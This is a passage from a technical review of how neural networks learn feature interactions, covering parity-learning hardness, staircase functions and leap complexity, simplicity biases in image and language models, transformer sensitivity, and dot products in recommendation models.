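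The fitting produces some of this sparsity. It minimises the total size of the AND and OR interactions, and there are twice as many interactions as outputs to match. For any table of outputs, even a random one, some solution with the smallest total has at least half of its interactions at exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues (2026) also allow each output to be off by up to 2% of the average difference between intact and masked scores, which makes further zeros possible. They reply that the objective encourages sparsity but does not guarantee it, and their counts are far below half. An earlier result supports them. Ren and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on sparsity, counted only AND interactions, so there was no split between AND and OR to optimise. They found averages of about 29 to 51 interactions out of 1,024 in three older language models, but their threshold was 5% of the largest interaction,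 so the counts are not directly comparable.

The group's proofs of sparsity depend partly on measurements. The 2023 proof assumes that the average score rises as more of the input becomes visible, which held for 84.5% to 89.9% of the sentences tested. The 2026 version also assumes a limit on how sharply that average can curve. Both bounds depend on a factor η, which measures how little positive and negative interactions of the same order cancel. Calculating η requires the total absolute strength of the interactions, and dividing that total by the salience threshold already limits how many interactions can be salient. The theorem therefore adds little once we know η. If the interactions cancel heavily, as the group reports for overfitted examples, the bound becomes loose.

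The order that the method records depends on the choice of variables. In the 2026 image experiments, Zhang and colleagues divided a feature map into 25 blocks, selected the ten with the largest average activation and left the other 15 visible throughout. An interaction among five blocks then appears as order 2 if only two of them were selected. If the ten blocks were chosen at random, all five would be selected only 0.5% of the time, and the most likely number selected would be two. The method can therefore record many complex interactions as simple ones. In a separate check of their sparsity conditions, the researchers merged the 25 blocks into 13 variables that covered the whole divided area. This needs 8,192 masked outputs per image, so it is feasible to count orders without keeping any blocks always visible, though with coarser patches.

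The most serious criticism comes from one of the group's own papers. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* reports fitting interactions to the same BERT model and sentence twice, from different starting values. Only 21% of the 100 strongest interactions were the same. To address this, the paper fits interactions to several networks together and keeps those the networks share, on the grounds that shared patterns are more likely to be real. This makes the results more repeatable but excludes anything that only one network has learned.

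Totals at each order may be more stable than the lists of individual interactions, but they still depend on the fit, because one OR interaction among six variables can also appear as 63 AND interactions of orders 1 to 6. To test the two-phase account properly, researchers would need to repeat the fit from many starting points at each stage of training and show that the choice of starting point doesn't change the distribution over orders at that stage.

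## Parity functions and the difficulty of each degree

The experiments so far used photographs, text and tables, for which nobody knows in advance which interactions a network has to learn. In a parity task, the experimenter chooses the interaction. Each input is a string of n random bits with values +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them, so it is −1 when an odd number of those k bits are −1. The network has to find the k bits from labelled examples alone. All of the target's weight is at degree k.

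Knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't help predict a parity label. If three bits matter and we know two of them, the label is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out that the parity of a wrong set of bits has zero correlation with the label, even if the set contains all but one of the right bits. In a majority vote, by contrast, each voter agrees with the outcome more than half the time.

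Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, show that one hidden layer of k+1 ReLU units can compute any parity of k bits, because the label depends only on the sum of those bits, which has k+1 possible values. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) gives a similar construction with k+1 threshold units. When a network at least this wide fails to learn a parity, it fails because gradient descent has not found suitable weights, not because the network is too small.

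### Why the gradients are tiny

Let N be the network's output and y the label. With the squared loss ½(N − y)², the gradient for a parameter w is

average of N × ∂N/∂w, minus average of y × ∂N/∂w

The first average does not involve the label, so all the gradient's information about the target comes from the second average, which is the correlation between the label and ∂N/∂w. At any given training step, ∂N/∂w is a fixed function of the input.

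Call this function h and scale it so that h² averages 1. Parities are uncorrelated with each other, so the squared correlations of h with all 2^n of them add up to 1. There are C(n,k) parities of degree k, so the average squared correlation of h with them is at most 1/C(n,k). The table shows this bound for 100 bits.

| Degree k | Possible targets, C(100,k) | Limit on the typical correlation |
|---|---|---|
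| 1 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 97 | 161,700 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |

An average over B examples has a random error of about 1/√B. Detecting a correlation of 0.0025 therefore takes about 160,000 examples, and detecting the much smaller correlation at degree 50 takes about 10²⁹. The last row imposes no limit because there is only one parity of all 100 bits.

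Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah proved a general version of this bound for every architecture in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). If a target comes at random from a collection of uncorrelated functions, the variance of the gradient across targets is at most G² divided by the number of functions, where G bounds the size of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. They also trained networks with one hidden layer of 10n units on parities drawn at random from all 2^n, most of which involve about half the bits. Learning became harder as n grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the argument to collections of targets that are only almost pairwise independent, so the argument does not require exact parities.

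### The limit on learning from averages

A tiny gradient does not by itself prove that learning fails, since many small gradients might together provide enough information to learn. The statistical-query model, which Kearns introduced in 1998, makes the argument precise. The learner submits a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average to within a tolerance τ, but never sees an individual example. The error can be anything up to τ, including whatever would mislead the learner most.

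Because the squared correlations add up to at most 1, no more than 1/τ² of the possible targets can have a squared correlation above τ² with a given query. For all the others, the same uninformative answer is within the tolerance. Q queries can therefore rule out about Q/τ² targets, and a learner that finds the right one needs

Q/τ² ≥ Ω(n^k)

where Ω means "at least a constant multiple of". This is the form Barak and colleagues give for small k. The same reasoning gives C(n,k) on the right-hand side for any k. With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound permits success at degree 3 after 17 queries, but at degree 50 it demands about 10²⁵.

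The bound covers gradient descent, assuming each gradient has an arbitrary error of size τ. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) notes that methods using approximate gradients are a special case of statistical queries. The bound does not cover learners that use individual examples. If the labels have no errors, each example gives a linear equation, modulo 2, about which bits matter, and about n examples are enough to solve the equations by Gaussian elimination. The data therefore contain enough information to identify the bits, and the difficulty comes from restricting the learner to averages.

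Elimination fails when some labels are wrong, because errors build up as the equations are added together. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* gives a method that handles noise in time 2^O(n/log n), which is faster than trying every parity but still nearly exponential. The statistical-query bound, however, is the same with and without noise, as *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise* (2021) observes.

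Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at each step, falls between these cases. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that an algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on individual inputs, so uninformative average gradients do not prove that stochastic training fails. Abbe and Boix-Adserà proved such a failure in *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022), for fully connected networks learning the sum of n bits modulo 8 from noisy labels. Their proof assumes that no algorithm can learn noisy parities in polynomial time.

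Shoshani and Shamir identify another gap in the statistical-query bound, which shows that every algorithm fails on *some* parity but not that any particular parity is hard. For example, a learner that always outputs the parity of all the bits needs no queries to get that function right. Yet in practice, networks often fail to learn it.

### Sparse parities: progress that the loss does not show

Ordinary networks do learn parities when k is small. Barak and colleagues trained networks on fresh examples with 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four mattered. Their 15 main configurations included networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units and single neurons with wave-like activation functions. Batches ranged from one example to 1,024. Every combination had at least one learning rate at which five or more of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. Small transformers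 also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more.

In almost all configurations, the error stayed near that of guessing for a long time and then fell abruptly. Two findings count against the explanation that the network searches blindly until it gets lucky. A blind search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. Widening the network would also add parallel searches and so should keep shortening the learning time, but learning times levelled off as the researchers increased the width to as many as three million units.

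While the loss was flat, the weights on the relevant bits grew steadily, and the loss fell only once these weights exceeded those on the irrelevant bits. The largest change in any weight since the start of training also showed this progress.

We can see why in a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. The gradient for the weight on bit i depends on the average of y × xᵢ over the inputs that switch the unit on. If bit i is relevant, xᵢ cancels its own copy in the label y and leaves a parity of k−1 bits. If it is irrelevant, the product is a parity of k+1 bits. The unit is on when most bits are +1, and for small k this majority function correlates more strongly with a parity of k−1 bits than with one of k+1 bits. The relevant weights therefore have larger gradients. With 101 bits and k = 4, the standard formula for majority gives gradients 32 times larger for relevant weights than for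 irrelevant ones.

About n^(k−1) examples are enough to detect the difference. This explains how training can find the relevant bits without trying sets one by one, though the number of examples needed still rises steeply with k. The proof for complete networks requires starting weights of ±1 and batches of about n^k examples. In the experiments, networks also learned from Gaussian and uniform starting weights and with batches of one example, which the proof does not cover. The experiments used small tasks, and when the researchers increased n further, the number of steps grew faster than the fitted power of n.

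When a network learns many sparse parities at once, its overall loss may fall smoothly even if it learns each parity abruptly. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), the loss on each parity falls sharply, but at different times. The fall in the weighted total of these losses is 22.6 times broader than the fall for the median task.

### High-degree parities and the starting weights

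The counting bound is the same for degrees k and n−k, so very complex parities might be as learnable as very simple ones. Abbe and Boix-Adserà proved a result of this form for fully connected networks whose starting weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Gradient descent with added noise can do noticeably better than always answering zero if and only if the target has a non-negligible coefficient at a degree whose distance from 0 or n does not grow with n. The lower bound does not depend on network size, and two layers achieve as much as any greater depth.

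Their proof gets around the weakness that Shoshani and Shamir describe. A fully connected network with independent starting weights treats all inputs alike, so if it can learn the parity of one set of k bits, it can learn the parity of every other set of k bits equally well. One fixed target therefore stands for C(n,k) targets. For a parity, the chance of beating the constant answer by ε is at most

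r√(sA)/2 + A/ε

where A = 1/C(n,k), s is the number of steps, and r is the learning rate times the cap on the network's gradient, divided by the size of the noise. With 100 bits, a million steps, r = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is below two in a billion at degree 50. At degree 3 the formula gives more than 1, so it rules nothing out.

The positive half of the theorem requires the right starting weights. The table, calculated here from the majority formula, shows how strongly a unit with 101 inputs, weights of +1 or −1, and an output of 1 or 0 correlates with parities of different degrees.

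| Degree | Size of the correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.00040 |
| 5 | 0.000012 |
| 51 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 97 | 0.000012 |
| 99 | 0.00040 |
| 101 | 0.040 |

A symmetry makes the correlations at even degrees zero, but adding a constant (a bias term) to the weighted sum removes the symmetry. Parities of the highest degrees become easier to learn again because weights of ±1 suit the full parity. Flipping any bit changes the unit's weighted sum by exactly 2 and also flips the label, so successive values of the sum alternate between the two labels, and the output layer only has to learn this alternation. Leaving a few bits out of the parity weakens this pattern but doesn't remove it.

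The pattern disappears with Gaussian starting weights, because flipping different bits changes the sum by different amounts. Shoshani and Shamir proved that the average squared correlation at degree k is below 6e^(−k/4), a bound that keeps shrinking up to the full parity. At degree 101, the typical correlation is below 0.000008, about 5,000 times smaller than with weights of ±1.

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that a network with one hidden layer and starting weights of ±1 learns the full parity perfectly in a single step of gradient descent on its output weights. It needs on the order of n⁴ ReLU units, or n² if their outputs are capped. If the parity leaves out a of the n bits, about n^(4+2⌈a/2⌉) units are enough, where ⌈a/2⌉ is a/2 rounded up. For a parity of 97 out of 100 bits, that is about 10¹⁶ units, ignoring constant factors. Fewer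 may suffice, but "efficiently learnable" here means only that the computation required grows as a power of n.

With Gaussian starting weights, the same kind of network stays exponentially close to guessing on any parity of at least half the bits. The proof is for noisy gradient descent on the correlation loss, −yN. Abbe and colleagues also studied starting weights of ±1 with Gaussian noise added. The full parity remains learnable if the noise's standard deviation is at most a constant divided by n, and becomes unlearnable if it is above some larger constant. What happens between these limits is unknown.

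Their experiments went beyond the conditions of the proofs by using three hidden layers and a more common loss. On 50 bits, networks learned something about the full parity with added noise of 0.1 or 0.2, but larger noise prevented learning. On 100 to 200 bits, even noise of 0.1 or 0.2 prevented it. Networks also failed to learn the full parity when their starting weights were drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2, or when the weights were ±1 with a fifth or more set to zero. But the choice of starting weights made no significant difference to learning parities of three or five bits.

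Shoshani and Shamir prove, in a slightly different setting, that networks starting from Gaussian weights fail to learn parities. Their result covers every fixed parity above a large minimum size. With 100 hidden units, 10,000 steps and noise of 0.1, the minimum for the full parity is about 1,300 bits. Unlike ordinary training, their version of gradient descent also adds noise as large as the starting weights at each step. The theorem therefore identifies a cause of failure but does not predict the parity size at which networks fail in practice.

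Nachum and Yehudayoff (2019), in *On Symmetry and Initialization for Neural Networks*, had already shown that choosing starting weights for their symmetry can determine whether a network learns the full parity. A designer who knows that the label depends only on how many bits are on can build that knowledge into the weights, but this is impossible for an interaction the designer has not thought of.

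### How far the parallel with context order goes

Abbe and Boix-Adserà's theorem is the closest proved counterpart to the claim that networks learn simple and complex interactions but not intermediate ones. Its result for complex interactions depends on special starting weights, which weakens the parallel. The proofs and experiments above show that networks starting from Gaussian weights also fail to learn high-degree parities, so difficulty rises with degree and does not fall again.

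The two arguments also count different things, though both involve binomial coefficients that peak in the middle. The learning strength F(m) depends on the number of contexts in which one pair of variables can appear, while the parity bound depends on the number of targets the learner has to tell apart. The parity bound doesn't assume that gradients are independent, because parities are exactly uncorrelated on random bits. However, it does require the inputs to be random bits, and the patches of a photograph are far from random.

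A dip in J(m) also doesn't show that a network has failed to learn a parity of intermediate degree. Suppose a network has perfectly learned the parity of six bits out of 12, which is exactly the kind of function that is hardest to learn by gradient descent. If every input bit is −1 and masking a bit sets it to +1, the score is the parity of the number of unmasked relevant bits. The curve then has a deep middle-order bottleneck, because the interaction between any two relevant bits has size 4 at context orders 0 and 10, 20% of that at orders 1 and 9, and at most 7% of that at orders 2 to 8.

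### Training with intermediate steps

All these limits assume that the learner sees only the final label. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested what happens when it gets more information. Each of their examples consisted of k small images of a line sloping up or down, and the label was the parity of the k slopes. One network learned from this label alone, while another also received the slope of each image. They trained the first for 20,000 steps and the second for only 2,500. The first still learned much more slowly, and when k was large enough it made no progress.

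Transformers can get similar help from a chain of thought, a series of intermediate results that the model writes before its answer. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) breaks a parity of k bits into k−1 products of two values each and includes the error on every product in the loss. When 50 of 100 bits are relevant, the learner then has to find 49 pairs, each among at most 10,878 candidates, instead of one set among about 10²⁹.

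The steps do not solve the original search problem, because writing them requires knowing which bits matter. The training data therefore already contain the information that the learner was supposed to find. The full parity uses every bit, so there is no subset to find, which makes it a fairer test of whether the steps themselves help. For that function, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable guarantee on learning with a chain of thought and a much less favourable one without it. The weaker guarantee does not prove that learning fails without the steps, but the difference agrees with the well-documented finding that intermediate steps help transformers learn parity.

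The model may not need to keep writing the steps. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) starts with the steps written out and replaces them with blank padding in stages, so the network must do the computation in its internal states. The paper's worked example has eight bits, four of them relevant, and three products to compute. In the experiments, each stage lasts 500 training steps, for a total of 2,000. If the method works for many more bits, a network could compute a parity of intermediate degree in a single pass, which it could not have learned to do from the labels alone.

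## When simpler structure is learned first

Most real targets combine terms of several degrees, unlike the isolated parities of the previous section. Learning the simple terms can help a network find the inputs that the complex terms depend on. The difficulty of such a target depends less on its highest degree than on how many new inputs the network has to find at once.

### Staircase functions

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two functions of three unknown bits out of n, where each bit is +1 or −1:

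x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃

The functions x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ both have degree 3. A linear method, which computes fixed features and trains only the weights that combine them, needs on the order of n³ examples to learn either one, where n is the number of inputs. A network with one hidden layer can learn the sum, known as a *staircase*, from a number of examples proportional to n, but it cannot learn x₁x₂x₃ alone from so few.

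A hidden unit with a smooth activation function and starting weights of about 1/√n shows why. As with the isolated parities, multiplying the label x₁x₂x₃ by x₁ leaves x₂x₃, so the useful part of the gradient for w₁, the weight on x₁, depends on how strongly the activation's slope correlates with x₂x₃. That correlation is roughly proportional to w₂w₃, or about 1/n. If the label also contains x₁ as a separate term, multiplying that term by x₁ leaves a constant, so the gradient doesn't shrink as n grows.

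The table follows the staircase with 100 bits, leaving out constant factors.

| Weight | Term that drives it | Gradient at the start | Once w₁ has grown | Once w₁ and w₂ have grown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | x₁ | 1 | – | – |
| w₂ | x₁x₂ | 0.1 | 1 | – |
| w₃ | x₁x₂x₃ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

Each weight that grows makes the next weight's gradient ten times larger. When x₁x₂x₃ is the only term in the target, all three weights start with a gradient of 0.01, and no easier term enlarges one of them first.

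Learning from small gradients takes many steps because each training example also adds noise. Over T steps with learning rate η, a gradient of 1/n moves a weight by ηT/n, while the noise moves it by about η√T. The gradient's contribution must reach the weight's starting size, 1/√n, and the noise's contribution must stay below it. This requires T/n to be larger than √T, so T must be larger than n². With 100 bits, that is about 10,000 steps for x₁x₂x₃, compared with about 100 for the staircase.

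### Leap complexity

*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) extended this to targets with larger gaps between terms, measured by the function's *leap*. For any ordering of the terms, we can find the maximum number of new inputs that a single term introduces. The leap is the smallest value of this maximum across all orderings.

| Function | Degree | Leap |
|---|---|---|
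| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 4 |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ | 2 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ | 6 | 4 |

They conjecture that a function with leap L takes about n^max(L−1, 1) training steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Leaps of 1 and 2 therefore both take about n steps, although a leap of 2 takes longer by logarithmic factors. For a product of six bits out of 100, the estimate is 10¹⁰ steps. Adding the product of the first three bits to the target reduces the estimate to 10⁴, and a full staircase reduces it to 100.

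The conjecture assumes that the inputs are independent random bits or Gaussian numbers, that training uses each example once, and that the network is fully connected with starting weights that favour no direction. It also assumes that the target depends on a fixed number of inputs as n grows. Some exact combinations of coefficients are exceptions, because symmetries can stall training even when the leap is 1.

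The 2023 proof covers less than the conjecture. It applies to two-layer networks trained on Gaussian inputs, one layer after the other, with limits on the size of the weights during training. The targets in the main multi-term result are nested products in which each term introduces a leap of at least 2.

In an experiment with ordinary training, Abbe and colleagues gave a network of 300 hidden units a target on n = 100 bits with terms of degree 1, 5, 9 and 14, so the leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The error fell in four drops, and learning the last term took roughly n⁴, or 10⁸, steps. By the same formula, learning the degree-14 term without the others would take 10²⁶ steps.

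A target with a small leap may still be hard to learn when many inputs matter, because leap complexity mainly measures how hard it is to find those inputs. Suppose the target is a weighted sum of 50 bits plus the parity of 25 of them. Its leap is 1 because the network can find all the relevant bits from the sum, but the network still has to compute the large parity. Abbe and colleagues note that this last step may be hard.

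### When large leaps matter less

Reusing examples can remove the penalty for a large leap. In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) trained a single unit on z³ − 3z, where z is one hidden direction among 5,000 input dimensions. This label has no linear correlation with z. The unit did not find the hidden direction when each step used new examples, but it clearly correlated with that direction after two steps on the same 15,000 examples. The second step in effect uses a transformed label, and some transformations of the label, such as its cube, do correlate with z.

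This does not help with an isolated parity. The label is +1 or −1, so any function of it is a constant plus a multiple of the label, and is still uncorrelated with each input. In the experiment, even functions such as z⁴ − 6z² + 3 also remained hard to learn. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) notes more generally that small changes to training can avoid lower bounds based on correlations, so the leap formula applies to particular training methods, not to gradient learning as a whole.

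Unbalanced inputs help with parities too. If each bit is +1 three-quarters of the time, the label x₁x₂x₃ averages +0.25 when x₁ is +1 and −0.25 when x₁ is −1, so the first bit is informative by itself. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, proved that randomly shifting the average of each bit gives most functions of a few bits a leap of 1. A two-layer network can then learn any such function from about n² examples. For a parity of 20 bits, however, the same three-quarters imbalance means that the label's average given any one bit is only ±0.5¹⁹, or about two in a million.

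Symmetry between features can delay learning even for simple targets. If swapping two hidden features doesn't change the function, a network learns their sum before their difference. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) shows this for the sum of two ReLU units, where the direction midway between them has a leap of 1 and the direction that separates them has a leap of 2.

In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) proved that no fixed number of training steps on the full dataset is enough to learn such hard directions when the dataset grows in proportion to the input size. They predict that a single unit learning z² from random starting weights needs about six examples per input dimension, while the best known method needs 0.5. In one run with 17.5 examples per dimension, the training error fell while the test error stayed near its starting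 value, and the unit found the hidden direction only later. The prediction about this late phase rests on a heuristic argument, though simulations support it.

### Low-order statistics in images and text

Natural data have no list of terms, so researchers measure which statistics of the data a network uses. The order of a statistic is the number of values multiplied together before averaging. The average of a single pixel is first-order, and the covariance of two pixels is second-order. This order describes the data, whereas context order, set order and degree describe a function.

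Refinetti and colleagues proposed in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) that networks use low-order statistics first. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Belrose, Pope and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on real images and evaluating them on altered images throughout training. They trained convolutional networks and Swin transformers for up to 65,536 steps on several datasets, including CIFAR-10.

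One test changed the images of one class as little as possible while giving them the average and covariances of another, so an edited aeroplane may still look like an aeroplane to a person. After 1,024 steps, the ConvNeXt networks assigned over 40% of these images to the class whose statistics they had received, compared with 10% for guessing. Another test used random images that matched either their class's averages (first-order information) or both its averages and covariances (adding second-order information), but had no other structure. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on the images with only first-order information. Later in training, results on both tests often fell below chance, so the networks had come to depend on other structure. Network size had little effect.

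Networks that generate images also learn simpler structure first. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained a network to remove noise from greyscale CIFAR-10 images. For about the first 1,000 steps, it did equally well on real images and on random ones with the same averages and covariances. For a simplified network, they also proved that learning pairwise structure takes a number of examples proportional to the input size, while learning fourth-order structure takes a number that grows at least as fast as the cube of the input size. If the two kinds of structure are correlated, the fourth-order kind also takes only a number proportional to the input size, because the pairwise structure leads the network to it, as in a staircase.

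In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024), Rende, Gerace and colleagues built artificial versions of a collection of children's stories, limited to interactions among at most 3, 9 or 33 tokens. They trained a four-layer BERT-style model on the real stories and measured its error on the artificial ones. The error changed little after 10,000 steps on the 3-token version and after 30,000 on the 9-token version. On the 33-token version, it was still falling at 100,000 steps. A small GPT model also learned low-order interactions first.

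The 33-token version is also the most realistic, so a model that is getting better at real stories might improve on it for reasons unrelated to interaction order. A controlled experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by training a simplified three-layer transformer on generated sequences with known four-way interactions. The model's error levelled off near the lowest value possible with pairs alone, then near the lowest possible with triples, before falling further.

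Larger language models follow a similar sequence. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 saved versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including transformers and two other architectures. They compared each model's predictions with the frequencies of single words and of runs of two to five words in its training data. During training, the predictions first matched single-word frequencies most closely, then those of pairs, and so on up to runs of five.

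Long word sequences are also rarer than short ones. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on training, therefore warns that networks may be biased toward frequent patterns, which are often simple in natural data, rather than toward simplicity itself.

A small experiment by Klute, Monsch and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting the predictions of neural network classification*, separates the two explanations. A network learned to classify points from two overlapping clouds using their two coordinates. The formulas for the clouds give correct log odds of 1/3 + (4/3)(x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂), so the single terms and the pair term have equal coefficients and affect every example. The average sensitivity of the network's output to each coordinate had settled at about 0.16 by epoch 120. The corresponding measure for the pair rose from 0.10 at epoch 120 to 0.18 at epoch 1,000, a delay that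 frequency cannot explain.

### Why transformers prefer insensitive functions

The *average sensitivity* of a yes-or-no function is the expected number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped alone. A parity of k bits has a sensitivity of k, because flipping any of them changes the answer. A majority vote among 101 bits has a sensitivity of only about 8, because a single vote rarely decides the outcome.

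Sensitivity also equals the average degree of the function's terms, weighted by their squared coefficients, so a preference for low sensitivity is a preference for low degree. For example, if a function has a sensitivity of 2, terms of degree 10 or above can carry at most a fifth of the total weight.

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra et al., 2022) found that transformers tend to compute less sensitive functions than LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences, both with random weights and after training. On functions that depended on only a few bits, transformers generalised almost perfectly even when some training labels were wrong, whereas LSTMs overfitted.

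Hahn and Rofin (2024) explain this preference in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*. Attention computes weighted averages over positions, so when the weight is spread over n tokens, changing one token moves the average by only about 1/n. If the answer is to be sensitive to many individual tokens, later parts of the network have to amplify these tiny differences, using large weights or a normalisation step that divides by a small number. This also amplifies small errors in the parameters. Hahn and Rofin prove that parameter settings that compute highly sensitive functions are therefore isolated, meaning that some nearby settings perform much worse. A transformer can represent parity over many tokens, but training is unlikely to reach such a setting and stay there.

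This theory predicts that difficulty rises steadily with degree and does not ease at the highest degrees. It ranks some functions differently from leap complexity because sensitivity describes how fragile the finished solution is, while leap describes how hard it is for training to find the relevant inputs. For example, a 14-step staircase with equal coefficients has an average degree of 7.5, so it is more sensitive than an isolated parity of five bits, which has a degree of 5. But the staircase has a leap of 1, and the parity has a leap of 5.

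### The dot product

A function of low degree can still be hard for a network to learn. Recommendation systems often represent a user and an advertisement as *embeddings*, which are learned lists of numbers, and score the match with a dot product, u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_kv_k. Every term multiplies two numbers, so the degree and the leap are both 2.

A standard ReLU network still has to approximate each multiplication with straight-line pieces. With two embeddings of 16 numbers each, it also has to find the 16 correct pairs among 496 possible ones. The leap formula doesn't account for this difficulty, because it assumes that only a few inputs matter, while a dot product uses all of them. A *factorization machine* (FM), a model that computes dot products directly, has the correct pairs built in.

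Engineers often add a standard network to feature interaction models and credit it with capturing complex interactions. In *Understanding DNNs in Feature Interaction Models*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) note that this explanation is disputed. They cite two studies that found dot products difficult for standard networks to learn, and another in which a ReLU network did worse than CrossNet, a model that multiplies features explicitly. If networks struggle to learn interactions between pairs of features, it is doubtful that their benefit comes from learning interactions among larger groups.

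Wang and colleagues propose that the added network improves the embeddings instead. In an FM, the gradient for one feature's embedding is the sum of the embeddings it interacts with, so updates stay within the directions those embeddings already cover. The embeddings can then collapse into a few directions. The added network supplies gradients in other directions.

The models were trained to predict clicks on two advertising datasets. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random clicked advertisement above a random unclicked one. The effective dimension measures how evenly the embeddings use the available directions.

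| Model | AUC, Avazu | Effective dimension, Avazu | AUC, Criteo | Effective dimension, Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM | 0.7848 | 89 | 0.8025 | 70 |
| FM with a network alongside | 0.7927 | 167 | 0.8137 | 182 |
| FM with a network on top | 0.7893 | 161 | 0.8050 | 73 |
| CrossNet | 0.7885 | 105 | 0.8118 | 162 |
| CrossNet with a network on top | 0.7934 | 170 | 0.8138 | 187 |

Adding the network improved AUC in every case and usually raised the effective dimension considerably. The exception was the FM on Criteo, where adding a network on top raised AUC by 0.0025 but barely changed the effective dimension. Better-spread embeddings therefore may not explain the whole benefit.

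The most informative experiment removed the activation functions from the network placed alongside the FM. Without them, the network could add only single-feature effects to the score, but the embeddings still spread over more directions. An added network can therefore help without computing any interactions. These results do not show whether standard networks can learn dot products, because no experiment tested that directly. To separate the explanations, one could freeze the improved embeddings, remove the network and refit the rest of the model. If the gain in AUC remained, it would have come from the embeddings.

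### What this predicts for middle orders

Networks learn low-order statistics first, and sensitivity makes each further degree harder to learn. The set-based account of training describes the same low-to-high sequence once the initial random interactions have faded. Under leap complexity, a middle-degree term can be easy or hard, depending on which other terms the target contains. None of these results predicts that networks learn low and high degrees well and middle degrees badly.

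A dip in J(m) can still appear, because context order counts something different. If each whole embedding is one input variable, the dot product has a flat curve, as the lone pair described earlier does. A network that failed to learn the dot product would be equally wrong at every context order.

The table gives the average size of the interactions among the three relevant bits as the network learns each term of the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, for large n. All the input bits are −1, and masking sets a bit to +1.

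| Terms learned | Lowest context order | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 5.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

After the last stage, J(m) is about 2 at the lowest order, 0.5 in the middle and 1 at the highest. The network has learned the target perfectly from few examples, and it has a clear middle-order bottleneck. The bottleneck appeared because the three-bit term strengthened interactions at the lowest and highest orders, not because the middle-order interactions weakened.

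This also suggests a test on photographs. If two classes have Gaussian pixel values and differ only in their averages and covariances, the ideal log odds contain only single-pixel and pairwise terms, so J(m) would again be flat. If image classifiers rely on such statistics for a stage early in training, their curves should flatten around the first thousand steps, then dip as the classifiers learn higher-order structure. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues reported a curve from that early stage.

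## Unable to learn, or merely not using

Weak middle-order interactions in a network are not necessarily a failure. The claim that networks "fail to learn" an interaction can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The network cannot represent the interaction | A proof that no setting of the weights produces it |
| Training does not find it | A target that requires the interaction, weights that would produce it, and training runs that end without it |
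| Training finds it late | Repeated measurements in which it appears after other interactions, on a target that contains it |
| The task does not need it | A correct score that lacks the interaction, or equal accuracy with and without it |

A parity of many bits is a clear example of an interaction that training does not find, and the last term of a staircase function is a clear example of one that it finds late.

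Networks can certainly represent interactions at middle context orders. Two ReLU units are enough for the 12-column table proposed earlier, in which the log odds jump from −2 to +2 at six ones and an input of all ones has interactions only at orders 4 and 5. If s is the number of ones, the exact score is

v = −2 + 4 max(0, s−5) − 4 max(0, s−6)

The published training curves don't show networks learning middle-order interactions late in training either. In the networks that Deng and colleagues tracked for their 2025 paper, the dip at middle orders lasted from epoch 10 to the end of training. The interactions that return during overfitting are high in set order, which is counted differently from the order used in those curves.

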